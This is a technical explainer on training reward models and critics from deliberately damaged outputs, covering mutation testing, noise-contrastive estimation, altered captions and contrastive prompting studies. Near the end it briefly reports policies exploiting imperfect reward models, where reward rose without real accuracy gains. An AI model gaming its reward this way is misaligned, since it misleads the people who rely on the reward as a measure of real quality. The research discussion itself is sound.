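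Suppose a program contains an unknown number N of real faults, and someone plants S more. Testers who don't know which are which then find n real faults and s planted ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, n/N is about the same as s/S, so

estimated N = n × S / s

If testers find 40 of 50 planted faults, along with 60 real ones, the estimated total number of real faults is 60 × 50 / 40 = 75, so about 15 should remain.

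Now suppose that testers had an 80% chance of finding each planted fault but only a 40% chance of finding each real one. If they found 60 real faults, the program probably contained about 150. The formula would still give 75, so the testers would expect 15 real faults to remain when there were about 90. In general, the estimate is about q/p times the true number, where q is the chance of finding a real fault and p is the chance of finding a planted one. The testers can't detect this error from their counts, because they would also have found 40 planted faults and 60 real ones if the estimate had been right. If they find every planted fault, they will conclude that no real ones are left, even if many are.

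The figures from Andrews and colleagues give an idea of how large the error can be. In Space, the median set of tests caught about 29 of the 38 real faults and 75% of the mutants. Treating the mutants as the planted faults gives an estimated total of 29/0.75, or about 39 faults, which is very close to the actual 38. In a smaller program called Replace, the hand-planted faults can stand in for the unknown ones. The median set caught about 22 of these 32 faults, but 93% of the mutants. The estimated total is then 22/0.93, or about 24, which suggests that two faults remain undetected when ten do.

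Planted faults that are harder to find than real ones cause the opposite error, making a program look worse than it is. The estimate is also noisy when few faults are planted. With only 10, finding seven instead of eight raises the estimate in the first example from 75 to 86.

A developer could use the same formula to estimate how many natural errors a critic has missed in a long proof or report. The ratio q/p would be especially hard to estimate in that case, because measuring q takes someone who can find the natural errors without the critic. The ratio might also be very low, because a critic trained on a corruptor's edits has practised on the same kind of error that the formula uses for comparison.

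### Faults written by language models

Fixed rules can make changes such as reversing a sign, but they can't reproduce the faults that come from a programmer's misunderstanding. Machine learning could produce faults that look more like the ones programmers make, and researchers have used it both to write such faults and to train programs that detect them. Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing Studies*, questioned the premise that a fault is realistic if its code looks like that of a real bug. They found that similarity in the text of the code did not reflect similarity in behaviour. There was already some evidence of this in the hand-planted faults that Andrews and colleagues examined.

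Language models can also plant a particular kind of fault. In 2025 Foster and colleagues described Meta's system for doing this in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*. An engineer names a concern, such as a leak of private data, and a language model writes a fault of that kind into existing code. The system keeps the fault only if the program still runs and passes all its current tests, so those tests miss every fault it keeps. A model then writes a new test that must pass on the original code and fail on the faulty version.

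The system produced 9,095 mutants and 571 new tests from 10,795 pieces of Android code. Engineers at Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed but judged only 36% relevant to privacy, so the faults evidently often led to useful tests even when they missed their intended target.

Keeping only mutants that pass the current tests also raises the share of equivalent mutants, since those always pass. Meta therefore had a language model look for them. When the model labelled a mutant equivalent, it was right 79% of the time, but it found only 47% of the equivalent mutants. Simple preprocessing raised these figures to 95% and 96%. A model can therefore recognise most equivalent mutants in practice, even though no method can recognise all of them.

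Mistakes by that model do Meta little harm. If it misses an equivalent mutant, no test can pass on the original and fail on the mutant, so the system wastes some computation and produces nothing. Running the code keeps the corruptor's errors out of the final product. Some self-play training has a comparable safeguard called inverse mutation testing, which undoes parts of a planted bug to confirm that each part contributes to the failure. A preference pair made from a damaged essay has no such check, so if the edit was neutral, the wrong label enters the training data.

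## What does a model learn from comparing clean outputs with damaged ones?

A reward model that compares enough clean and damaged outputs learns how much more common an output is among clean outputs than damaged ones. This matches quality if flaws are the only consistent difference between the two groups. If the groups also differ in length, style or authorship, the model learns those differences too. This result comes from noise-contrastive estimation, a statistical method, and explains much of what happened when researchers trained a reward model on altered image captions in 2026.

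### The best possible score

*Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) estimates an unknown probability distribution from samples by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise drawn from a known distribution. When a model compares clean outputs with damaged ones, the clean outputs serve as the data and the damaged ones as the noise.

Let p(y) be the share of clean outputs that are exactly y, and q(y) the share of damaged outputs that are exactly y. Suppose the mixture contains equal numbers of both, and the classifier gives y a probability D(y) of being clean. The contribution of y to the average loss is then proportional to

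−p(y) log D(y) − q(y) log(1 − D(y))

The derivative with respect to D(y) is zero when p(y)/D(y) = q(y)/(1 − D(y)), so the best possible answer is D(y) = p(y)/(p(y) + q(y)). Written as log odds, this is

log [D(y)/(1 − D(y))] = log [p(y)/q(y)]

The Bradley-Terry loss leads to the same ratio. Take any two outputs, a and b, and suppose that each pair combines a randomly drawn clean output with a separately drawn damaged one. The pair can arise with a as the clean output, which has probability p(a)q(b), or with b as the clean output, which has probability p(b)q(a). The loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the actual share of such pairs in which a is the clean one:

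sigmoid(s(a) − s(b)) = p(a)q(b) / [p(a)q(b) + p(b)q(a)]

Solving for the scores gives s(y) = log [p(y)/q(y)] plus a constant. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model only has to rank outputs correctly, so an ordinary classifier can replace the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose a task has only three possible outputs, each giving a different year for the Battle of Waterloo. The policy usually gets the year right but sometimes writes the wrong century. The corruptor usually changes the decade, but a tenth of its copies still have the right year because it edited something harmless.

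| Year given | Share of clean outputs | Share of damaged outputs | Ratio | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815 | 90% | 10% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 1915 | 8% | 10% | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| 1825 | 2% | 80% | 0.025 | −3.69 |

The correct year gets the highest score. But 1915, which is wrong by a century, scores 3.47 higher than 1825, which is wrong by a decade. This happens because the ratio depends only on how often each error occurs in the two groups, not on how bad the error is, and 1915 is an error that the policy makes and the corruptor rarely does. A reward model trained this way would be good at rejecting the corruptor's errors but poor at rejecting the policy's own.

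The derivation assumes that clean and damaged outputs are drawn separately, but a corruptor usually pairs each output with its own damaged copy. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, work through a case in which 80% of clean outputs are right and the edit always turns right outputs wrong and wrong outputs right. With separate draws, the right version scores log 16 (about 2.8) above the wrong one. When each output is compared only with its own damaged copy, the right version still scores higher in this case, but the gap is half as large, at log 4 (about 1.4).

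### Unintended differences

Suppose a corruptor damages essays by deleting paragraphs, so that 70% of the clean essays are long but only 30% of the damaged ones are. If length is unrelated to the rest of the content within each group, the log ratio is the sum of a content term and a length term. A long essay then scores about 1.7 higher than a short one with the same content, since log(0.7/0.3) − log(0.3/0.7) ≈ 1.7. More data of the same kind won't remove this bonus, because it is part of the best possible score.

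Human labels have a similar problem. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* describes length as an almost inevitable bias, since people usually prefer more detailed answers, which take more words. A corruptor at least controls how its damaged copies differ from the originals.

Clean and damaged outputs need the same mix of lengths within each kind of content, not just overall. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small table of probabilities, which can be read as two topics and two lengths. Among clean outputs, 80% of those on topic A are short and 80% of those on topic B are long. Among damaged outputs, the proportions are reversed. Half of each group is short overall, but the best scorer still favours short outputs on topic A and long ones on topic B.

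### Damage that is too easy to spot

A classifier can separate very different groups without learning much about either. Gutmann and Hyvärinen therefore recommend noise that resembles the data in some respect (*Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, 2012). *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an extreme case in which a classifier trained to tell images from random noise becomes very accurate without learning anything meaningful about images. Its weights then practically stop changing.

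The Bradley-Terry loss has the same weakness, because its gradient shrinks as the score gap grows. About 75 pairs with a gap of 5 points provide as much training signal as one pair with equal scores.

Easy pairs can also make the scores wrong. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) uses two bell curves of width 1, centred on m and −m. The true log ratio at x is 2mx, so the correct slope is 6 when m is 3. But the curves then barely overlap, and in a sample of 100 points from each, every point from the first curve will usually be positive and every point from the second negative. A steeper slope then always reduces the loss, so the fitted slope grows without limit. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls such a gap between distributions a density chasm and found that collecting more samples was a very inefficient solution. It instead creates intermediate distributions, estimates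 the ratio between each neighbouring pair and adds up the logs. A corruptor could do something similar by damaging an output in stages.

Damage can also be too slight. In the original statistical method, noise with the same distribution as the data works well, because the statistician knows the noise distribution and can add its log to the classifier's log ratio to recover the data distribution. A reward model uses the ratio itself, so if damaged outputs had exactly the same distribution as clean ones, the ratio would be 1 everywhere and every output would get the same score.

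The noise also has to cover everything that occurs in the data. If a phrase appears in clean outputs but never in damaged ones, its ratio is infinite, and nothing in the data limits how much the reward model favours it.

### Learning to undo the damage

Training a model to repair outputs teaches it about the same clean distribution in a different way. In *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models*, Bengio, Yao and colleagues (2013) use a model that takes a damaged example and samples a possible original according to how likely each one is given the damage. They repeatedly damage an example and repair it, starting each round with the previous repair. They prove that the examples produced this way eventually follow the distribution of the clean data, provided that the repair model approaches the true probabilities as its training data grow and that the process can move between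 all possible examples. The proof covers text as well as images, and many kinds of damage.

Small, local damage is easier for the repair model to fix because only a few originals could have led to a given damaged copy. If the damage erased everything, repairing it would be as hard as producing an output from nothing.

Even a model that repairs damage perfectly will reproduce the errors that were already in the clean outputs. If 8% of the clean sentences date Waterloo to 1915, the model will still give 1915 in 8% of cases.

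### A reward model trained on altered captions

Li and colleagues tested damaged outputs on reward models that score responses about images. They took image captions from a public collection and changed facts in them, for example turning "a red fence" into "a blue fence". The two captions have the same author, style and length, but differ in one fact about the picture. About two-thirds of the changes were substitutions like this one. The others attached the end of a different caption, shuffled and dropped sentences, or used the caption of another image. A simple program made 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core.

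The researchers used Qwen3-VL, a family of models that process images and text. At each layer, such a model computes a list of numbers, h, for every piece of text, or token. The score of a caption is

score = w · (average of h over the caption's tokens)

where w is a list of weights called a linear head. The researchers trained only the head and left the rest of the model frozen. For the version with 2 billion parameters, this meant training 2,048 numbers. In each small batch of eight pairs, they compared every clean caption with every damaged one, so one comparison in eight was between a caption and its own copy.

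The table compares the head on the 32-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The benchmarks consist mainly of pairs of responses, and a judge's score is how often it prefers the better one.

| Benchmark | Head trained on altered captions | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 72.4% | 65.8% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 73.3% | 72.8% |
| MMRB2, average of four tasks | 59.9% | 59.7% |

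Only the lead on VL-RewardBench is large enough to be clear, and it depends on the benchmark's mix of pairs. About 60% of them test for hallucinations, which are claims about things that aren't in the image. Hallucinations resemble the planted errors, and the head got 81.0% of those pairs right. It got 66.3% of the reasoning pairs right but 47.5% of the general ones, which is slightly worse than chance.

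The head used no human preference labels for training, but Li and colleagues did use labelled data to choose which layer to read. That choice added 5.8 points to the head's score on the 4-billion-parameter model. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 64.6% when asked to judge MMRB2 directly, 4.7 points better than the head. The head takes much less compute to run because it doesn't write out a judgment, but the experiment doesn't show that damaged captions can teach a model to judge better than it already could.

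With the 2-billion-parameter model frozen, heads trained on 15,000 altered-caption pairs scored 2 to 5 points higher on VL-RewardBench than heads trained on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a more expensive, curated collection of AI-labelled pairs. The altered captions were longer, so those heads also saw more text. When the researchers trained the whole model on RLAIF-V instead of only a head, the results matched or beat those from the altered captions on most measures.

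Changing more words made the damage easier to detect but barely affected the overall results:

| Changes per caption | Accuracy on new altered captions | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench | VL-RewardBench, general pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 67.3% | 70.9% | 63.0% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.3% |
| 13.6 on average | 99.6% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 54.7% |

This is a little surprising, because easy pairs are supposed to teach little. The head probably learns the same thing from a caption with 13 wrong colours and numbers because the caption still differs from the original only in its facts. The easier task may have caused the fall on the general pairs, but that result comes from a single run on 181 pairs. Li and colleagues also tried many changes to the training procedure, including using four times as many pairs, and none changed the benchmark score by more than 1.4 points.

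### Mismatched captions and mismatched web text

Training on a different kind of easy pair did not work. Li and colleagues trained a model to prefer an image's own caption to the caption of another image. The model chose correctly 99% of the time, but its score on Multimodal RewardBench fell to 55.9%. When trained on altered captions instead, the same model scored 58.2%. The contrast was similar for generated images. Training on mismatched images gave 52.7% agreement with the benchmark's labels, slightly less than the 53.2% from always choosing the more common label, while training on images with planted errors gave 56.0%.

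The log ratio explains why. Let x be the image and y the caption. If the rejected captions come from random other images, the best score is

log [p(y given x) / p(y)]

which measures how strongly the caption is associated with the image. Suppose 90% of captions are accurate, whatever their topic. The rejected captions were also accurate descriptions of their own images at the same rate, so the 90% appears in both the top and bottom of the ratio and cancels. What remains is whether the topic fits. A caption about horses scores well for a picture of horses whether or not it gives the fence the right colour.

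Mismatched text has worked better in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a related study with several of the same researchers. They split mathematical web text into a 512-token beginning and a 1,024-token continuation, then trained a reward model to prefer the true continuation to those of other passages in the same batch. The rejected text was undamaged and could be good mathematics. After 11 million tokens of training, a 3-billion-parameter model had gained 7.7 points on RewardBench 2, a test of general preferences. It gained 16.1 points on mathematics and 5.4 on safety, though the training text was not about safety.

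The gain depended on how similar the rejected continuations were. When Fan and colleagues cut the text anywhere, even mid-sentence, many passages in a batch came from the same document. When they cut only between sentences, their procedure discarded many passages, the rest came from less similar sources, and the gain was only 0.8 points. They attribute the smaller gain to easier comparisons, which is plausible, but the two procedures also gave the model different text to learn from.

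This probably explains most of the contrast with captions. When two continuations come from the same document, the model can't pick the right one by topic, so it has to learn something about how an argument proceeds. A random caption is usually about something else. Larger batches also helped, because the model then compared each beginning with more wrong continuations. The gain rose from 1.0 point with batches of eight to 7.7 points with batches of 32.

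The benefit was smaller when Fan and colleagues used a reward model to train a policy. A 3-billion-parameter policy solved 26.8% of the competition-style problems in MATH before training, and 42.0% after training with a 7-billion-parameter web-text reward model. It reached 39.9% when trained with the same reward model as it was before its training on web text. So only about 2 points of the 15-point gain came from what the reward model had learned by comparing continuations. The better of two reward models trained on curated preferences brought the policy to 43.9%.

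Web text was more useful as preparation for training on human labels. Training on a mixture of existing preference collections raised a plain 3-billion-parameter model's RewardBench 2 score by 6.5 points, or by 10.4 points if the model had trained on web text first. A model that had already learned to follow instructions gained 13.1 points, so web text provided only part of the benefit of instruction training.

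Fan and colleagues also had to stop scores from drifting, because noisy pairs can produce a few responses with extreme scores. When the reward model chose among many candidates, it tended to pick those responses, and its choices eventually became worse than random. Penalizing the square of each score solved the problem.

### Learning the author instead of the error

One way to get realistic bad outputs is to take them from a weaker writer. Li and colleagues tried this by training a head to prefer captions written by people over a model's captions of the same images. The head scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing would score 50%. It had learned to recognise human writing, but models wrote both responses in each benchmark pair, and choosing the more human-looking one was wrong more often than right.

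The head also did worse than random choice in all four tests where it picked the best of 16 captions for each image. In one test, 42.2% of its picks mentioned an object that wasn't there, compared with 37.0% of randomly chosen captions. The problem went away when the researchers instead compared the policy's captions with altered copies of the same captions, so that both sides had the same author. The head then scored 68.9% on the benchmark.

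Length was harder to control. The altered captions were on average about 5% shorter than the originals, and comparisons between different images introduced larger length differences. The safety and bias category of Multimodal RewardBench is very sensitive to length. The head on the 2-billion-parameter model got 99.8% of these pairs right and the head on the 8-billion-parameter model got 18.7%, although both had trained on the same captions. In repeated runs, the smaller model's head tended to give longer responses lower scores, while the larger model's head gave them higher scores. The length preference therefore depended on both the corruptor's edits and how each model represented length internally, which would be hard to predict without testing.

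### Equal scores and different abilities

The head learns the difference between clean and damaged outputs, so different kinds of damage produce different heads. Li and colleagues showed this by dividing their altered captions using CLIP, an older model that scores how well a caption fits an image. They trained one head on the quarter of the pairs in which the alteration lowered the CLIP score most, and another on the quarter in which it barely changed the score.

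The two heads scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the relevant parts of Multimodal RewardBench. On the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench, one scored 72.0% and the other 78.4%. The order was reversed for reasoning, at 63.4% and 56.8%. Someone who chose between the heads by their Multimodal RewardBench scores would have missed both differences.

It is less clear which feature of the damage caused this difference. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens, and the captions average 150 words, so in 43% of the pairs the alteration came after the cutoff. The researchers drew the quarter of pairs with almost no effect from this group. The heads may therefore differ because one was trained on early errors and the other on late ones, not because some errors were subtler.

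### Recognising planted errors and choosing good outputs

The heads trained on altered captions reliably detected planted errors. Li and colleagues had a language model add a single error to some of the policy's captions, and made other edits with fixed rules. Every scorer they tested rated the original higher at least 93% of the time. They also made edits that kept the caption true, to test whether the heads simply penalised edited text. The head on the 2-billion-parameter model rated the original above a true edit 51% of the time, which is close to chance, so it was evidently responding to more than signs of editing. An untrained model that scored captions by their probability rated the original higher 91% of the time.

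But these heads couldn't choose the most truthful of 16 captions that the policy had written. The captions they chose contained about as many hallucinations as the policy's default caption, or more. In one test, 34.6% of the default captions mentioned an object that wasn't there, compared with 37.6% of those chosen by the 8-billion-parameter head. A perfect selector would have reached 6.6%. Training a head on altered copies of the policy's own captions did not solve the problem by itself, since that head also did no better than random selection.

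The Waterloo example shows how this can happen. A caption's score depends on how much it resembles the corruptor's work, but the corruptor produced none of the 16 captions. The policy made the errors in them, and those errors are also common among the clean captions.

The heads were more useful for difficult questions with definite answers. On questions where an 8-billion-parameter policy was often confidently wrong, the most common of its 16 answers was right 66.8% of the time, while the answer selected by the smaller head was right 77.6% of the time. But the untrained model that scored answers by their probability reached 76.0%, so the training on damaged captions added little.

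Li and colleagues then changed only the pairs. They had the policy produce several outputs for each task, used automatic checks to find which were right, and paired right outputs with wrong ones. For captions, the check compared the objects mentioned with a list of objects known to be in the image. A head trained on 3,462 such pairs reduced the share of captions with a missing object by 5.1 percentage points compared with the policy's default captions. The reduction was 4.1 points on a captioning task they had left out of training. The same head was a worse judge, scoring 61.5% on VL-RewardBench compared with 67.9% for the head it replaced.

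The same thing happened with generated images. Choosing at random among 12 candidates gave an image that matched the request 76.5% of the time. A head trained on verified successes and failures raised this rate by 5.4 points, and heads trained on planted errors in images raised it by 2.5. A head trained on altered captions lowered it by 6.5 points.

The errors that helped most were the policy's natural ones, but the researchers needed an external check to label them, so this solution isn't available where no check exists. For captions, the same check supplied the training labels and the final measurement, so the improvement may not extend to errors it can't detect, such as a wrong colour.

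Training the policy itself gave a weaker result. Li and colleagues used DPO on pairs of the policy's own outputs and found fewer hallucinations whether they chose the better output with a reward model, with an automatic check or at random. The share of mentioned objects that were wrong fell from 8.3% to 7.9%, 7.3% and 8.2% respectively. They conclude that the labels added little in this experiment.

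### When many of the originals are wrong

A clean output can already contain the error that the corruptor is meant to add. Li and colleagues calculate how many wrong originals the method can tolerate in a simple case. In that case, each output is either right or wrong about one fact, a share h of the originals is right, and the edit always reverses the fact. The training label always marks the original as better, so it is correct with probability h.

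Let Δ be the score of the right version minus the score of the wrong one. The average Bradley-Terry loss is

−h log sigmoid(Δ) − (1 − h) log sigmoid(−Δ)

Its derivative is sigmoid(Δ) − h, which is zero when

Δ = log [h/(1 − h)]

| Share of originals that are right (h) | Margin (Δ) | Version that scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | right |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | right |
| 0.4 | −0.41 | wrong |

As with randomly swapped labels, the signal vanishes when half the labels are wrong and reverses when more than half are. Li and colleagues restrict their result to values of h above one half. How long the method remains useful depends partly on whether strong models stay above that threshold on the hardest tasks. The margin also doesn't depend on how important the fact is. A trivial detail that 90% of originals get right produces a larger margin than an essential one that 60% get right.

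The assumption that an edit corrects every wrong original is realistic for a yes-or-no claim or the direction of a comparison sign, but too pessimistic for a date. Suppose there are 100 equally common wrong years, and an edit to a wrong year restores the right one only 1% of the time. The margin is log [h/(0.01(1 − h))], which is 4.2 even when only 40% of the originals are right, and becomes negative only when h falls below about 1%.

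This protection disappears if the wrong originals share the same mistake. Suppose 40% of essays correctly date Waterloo to 1815, the other 60% date it to 1816, and the corruptor replaces either year with a random one. Most pairs teach the reward model that both years are better than random ones. In the few pairs that contain both 1815 and 1816, 1816 is the original 60% of the time. The margin between them is again −0.41, and the reward model learns to prefer the more common, wrong year.

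## How have language models been trained on deliberately worse answers?

Li and colleagues damaged captions with fixed rules, but in most earlier work a language model wrote the worse answer. Researchers produced two answers by varying the instructions, the model that answered, the question or the facts. They then ranked the answers by how they had produced them, instead of using a judge. This method assumes that one process gives the better answer, which is false for some pairs.

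### Asking for a bad answer

The simplest method is to ask a model to behave badly. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) did this with Meta's LLaMA models, which had not been trained as assistants. They made two copies of each conversation and inserted a short description before the assistant's reply, one calling for a harmless response and the other for a harmful one. The same model then wrote both replies. They labelled the "harmless" reply as better, trained a reward model on the pairs and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning. They worded the two descriptions as similarly as possible because a reward model learns any consistent difference between the two groups of replies.

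In one conversation, a user wants to make an insulting claim about someone. Given the harmless prompt, the model replied that this was a bad idea because the claim was probably false and could seriously affect the person's life. Given the harmful prompt, it replied, "By all means, please do". The usual alternative was to have a model compare two replies to the same prompt. In this conversation, both of those replies went along with the user, but the comparing model still gave one a 58% chance of being better.

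Yang and colleagues also tested the labels separately from the answers. They kept the contrasting answers but had the model compare and relabel them, then trained a second policy on the relabeled answers. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels.

| Task | 7-billion-parameter model wrote the replies | 30-billion-parameter model wrote the replies |
|---|---|---|
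| Harmlessness | 86.0% | 54.6% |
| Helpfulness | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 88.8% | 36.4% |

The smaller model was much more reliable at writing a worse reply on request than at recognising one. The larger model judged replies well enough that this advantage mostly disappeared. The result for outlines is less certain, because in a related test GPT-4 chose a policy trained on the larger model's own comparisons 64% of the time, while human raters slightly preferred the policy trained on labels from the prompts. Models have become far better judges of everyday chat since 2023, so this method is probably now most useful for tasks that are still hard to judge.

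The label is right only if the model does what the prompt asks. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that models can misunderstand instructions and that their output is partly random, so the "good" reply may be the worse one. It addresses this by having the model score both replies, which means relying on a judge again. Modern assistants may also refuse to write a harmful reply, and the refusal would then go into the training data as the worse answer.

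### Taking the worse answer from a weaker model

In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) assumed that models give better answers when they are larger and when their prompts contain more and better examples. For a question about the risks of public Wi-Fi, for instance, they would rank an answer from a 30-billion-parameter model above one from a 13-billion-parameter model with fewer examples.

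They collected answers to 10,000 questions from five combinations of LLaMA model and prompt. The table lists the combinations in their assumed order, from best to worst. The last column shows how many of 160 comparisons each one won against Alpaca, another model of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Parameters | Examples in the prompt | Wins against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | three, specially written | 77 |
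| 30 billion | five standard | 39 |
| 13 billion | three standard | 17 |
| 7 billion | three standard | 12 |
| 7 billion | one standard | 12 |

The order was right on average, except for a tie at the bottom. But the prompt mattered more than the size of the model. With the specially written examples, the 7-billion-parameter model won 52 comparisons, more than the 30-billion-parameter model won with five standard examples, so ranking by size alone would have put those two in the wrong order.

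A ranking that is right on average can still be wrong for many pairs, so Kim and colleagues used two filters. The first removed answers with phrases such as "I don't know", along with pairs in which the preferred answer was both shorter than the other and clearly shorter than average. The second kept a pair only if a reward model trained on answers from the website Stack Exchange also scored the preferred answer higher.

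The final reward model agreed with people's choices in 65.2% of helpfulness comparisons, the same as a model trained on 11,738 human-labelled comparisons. Without the filter for phrases and length, agreement fell to 55.5%, below the 59.4% achieved by always choosing the longer answer. The assumption about model size was therefore not enough, and much of the success came from the researchers also assuming that very short answers are usually failures.

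*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tested a similar idea with newer models. It made preference pairs from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The model trained on these pairs generally improved more when the two sets of answers differed more in quality, until the benefit levelled off. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on data generated with the 3-billion-parameter model performed as well as one trained on Tülu 3, an established preference dataset.

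This extends the idea to cases where the better answer comes from a model weaker than the one in training. It fits the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between two scores. The size of the difference doesn't fully determine the gain, though, since one dataset gave a smaller gain than its difference predicted. Style could also interfere. Li and colleagues' reward model learned to recognise the writer when it compared human captions with a model's. Models from one family probably write more alike, which may be why the Qwen pairs worked better.

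Someone still has to know which of the two models is better at the task. That is easy when one has 72 billion parameters and the other has 0.5 billion, but harder when both are strong and nobody can grade their answers. A related method, SPIN, instead assumes that human answers are better than those of the model being trained.

### Answering a slightly different question

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) created worse answers by having a model answer a different request well. They selected 20,582 requests that people had made to chatbots and had the model answer each one normally. The model then wrote a related request with a different meaning and answered that as well as it could. The second answer is fluent and on topic but should fail to address the original request. Answers from weak models and hostile prompts, by contrast, are often bad in obvious ways.

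The researchers used these pairs to train a judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which writes out its reasoning before choosing the better answer. The judge assessed each pair 15 times. The researchers kept one assessment that agreed with the label and discarded the pair if none did. They then trained the judge on these assessments and used the improved judge to produce the next round of training data.

Over five rounds, the judge's score on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. The same training on human-labelled pairs reached 87.0%. Altering the question also worked better than asking directly for a bad answer, scoring 83.8% after one round compared with 80.7%. This is probably because a model asked for a bad answer makes it bad in ways that are easy to spot.

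The improvement was uneven. The score on RewardBench's harder chat questions rose from 58.9% to 84.2%, but the reasoning score rose only from 78.5% to 81.0%, even though all the training requests came from a reasoning category. Many of the harder chat pairs come from the LLMBar test set, whose makers also produced wrong answers by responding to a related instruction, so the judge had been trained on the same kind of error. On MT-Bench, which compares judges with human preferences on ordinary chat, agreement barely changed, rising from 77.8% to 78.9%.

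The method assumes that a good answer to the altered question is a bad answer to the original one. This assumption fails in one of Wang and colleagues' published examples. The task is to find the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers use the same formula to reach 35% and differ only in phrases such as "percentage difference" and "percentage increase". The edit made the answer neither better nor worse, but the pair is still labeled. The judge's written assessment describes both answers as accurate and clear, but scores one a point lower for less precise wording.

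Discarding pairs when no assessment agrees with the label removes few such cases. A judge that guessed at random would agree with the label at least once in 15 attempts more than 99.99% of the time, and a judge that favoured the other answer in 80% of attempts would still do so 96% of the time. The training data would then include an invented reason for a preference, which is arguably worse than a wrong label alone.

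Overall test scores may not reveal these mistakes. When *Aligning to Illusions* swapped 10% of its training labels, the reward model's accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, but 11% of its preferences flipped.

### Inserting false statements

Changing individual facts gives more control over the error. In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that processes images, to add plausible mistakes to 17,000 reference answers to questions about images. The model added objects that often appear in similar scenes, and changed the attributes of objects or the relationships between them. One reference answer describes two men in a small boat, one standing and watching a television while the other rows. In the damaged version, the men have fishing poles, the man who was standing is sitting,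 and both are watching the television.

The researchers also damaged the image by adding visual noise, then gave the policy the reference answer one word at a time. At each position, they recorded the policy's most probable next word. For a picture of a knife and a plate, noise can make "fork" more likely than "plate", because the policy relies more on which words usually occur together. These mistakes come from the policy itself and change as it learns, so they should resemble its natural errors more closely than GPT-4V's do.

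Zhou and colleagues then used DPO to train LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, to prefer the reference answers. The table shows how often its captions mentioned objects that weren't in the image.

| Training | Captions with an absent object | Mentioned objects that were absent |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 66.8% | 12.7% |
| Noisy images only | 50.4% | 9.6% |
| Inserted statements only | 39.6% | 6.3% |
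| Both | 31.8% | 5.4% |
| Human corrections, from a separate dataset | 44.6% | 7.9% |

A model can lower the figures in the first column just by writing shorter captions, but those in the second column depend less on length and fell by more than half. LLaVA's developers had already trained it on the collection that supplied the reference answers, so the improvement probably came from the contrast with the errors rather than from new examples of good answers.

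This method assumes that the reference answers are right. If one mentions a dog that isn't in the picture, training makes the policy more likely to mention it. The method also depended on GPT-4V, a much stronger model than the policy. In 2026, Li and colleagues trained reward models without a stronger model by using a simple program to edit captions, but those reward models couldn't pick out the policy's most truthful captions.

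### From a better detector to a better policy

A reward model that detects errors better seems likely to train a better policy. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests this. Its method alternates between training a critic to tell good solutions from bad ones and training a policy to get high scores from the critic.

In the simplest version, expert solutions count as good and the policy's solutions as bad, so the critic can succeed by recognising who wrote each solution. The next version also counts the policy's solutions as good if they reach the expert's final answer. Further versions add damaged copies of expert solutions to the bad group. A program makes these by changing numbers slightly, swapping the final answer with an earlier number or reversing arithmetic signs. The copies keep the expert's style, so style becomes a less useful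 clue.

The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics. The third column is the gain from using the critic to choose among 16 solutions instead of picking one at random.

| Training data for the critic | AUROC | Gain from choosing | Policy's accuracy at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert against policy | 62% | 4 points | 31% |
| With answer agreement | 77% | 8 points | 56% |
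| Adding changed numbers | 78% | 10 points | 58% |
| Adding swapped numbers | 84% | 15 points | 56% |
| Adding changed symbols | 85% | 18 points | 56% |

Using the best critic to choose among 16 solutions raised accuracy from 56% to about 74%. The policy could therefore already solve many of the problems it got wrong on the first attempt, and the critic could often identify the correct solutions. But reinforcement learning with the same critic didn't make the policy more likely to produce them.

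One possible reason is that selection works as long as the highest-scoring solution is correct, while this kind of reinforcement learning depends on the size of every score. It makes each solution more or less likely according to how far its score is from the group's average. The damage improved the order of the scores but made them less accurate as probabilities, with the calibration error rising from 22% to 31%.

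Training also changes what the policy writes, so the policy can move towards solutions that the critic overrates. The paper describes this risk in its experiments on harder questions, where the reward sometimes rose without a lasting gain in accuracy. The problem was more common when the critic scored solutions in finer detail.

The choice of policy may matter too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers in the training data with the model's own most common wrong answers. Qwen models still improved on new problems when nearly all the answers were wrong. Llama models tended to earn high rewards in training but did less well on new problems. A Qwen policy might therefore benefit little from a better critic, but this can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy was only 31% with the worst critic in the table.

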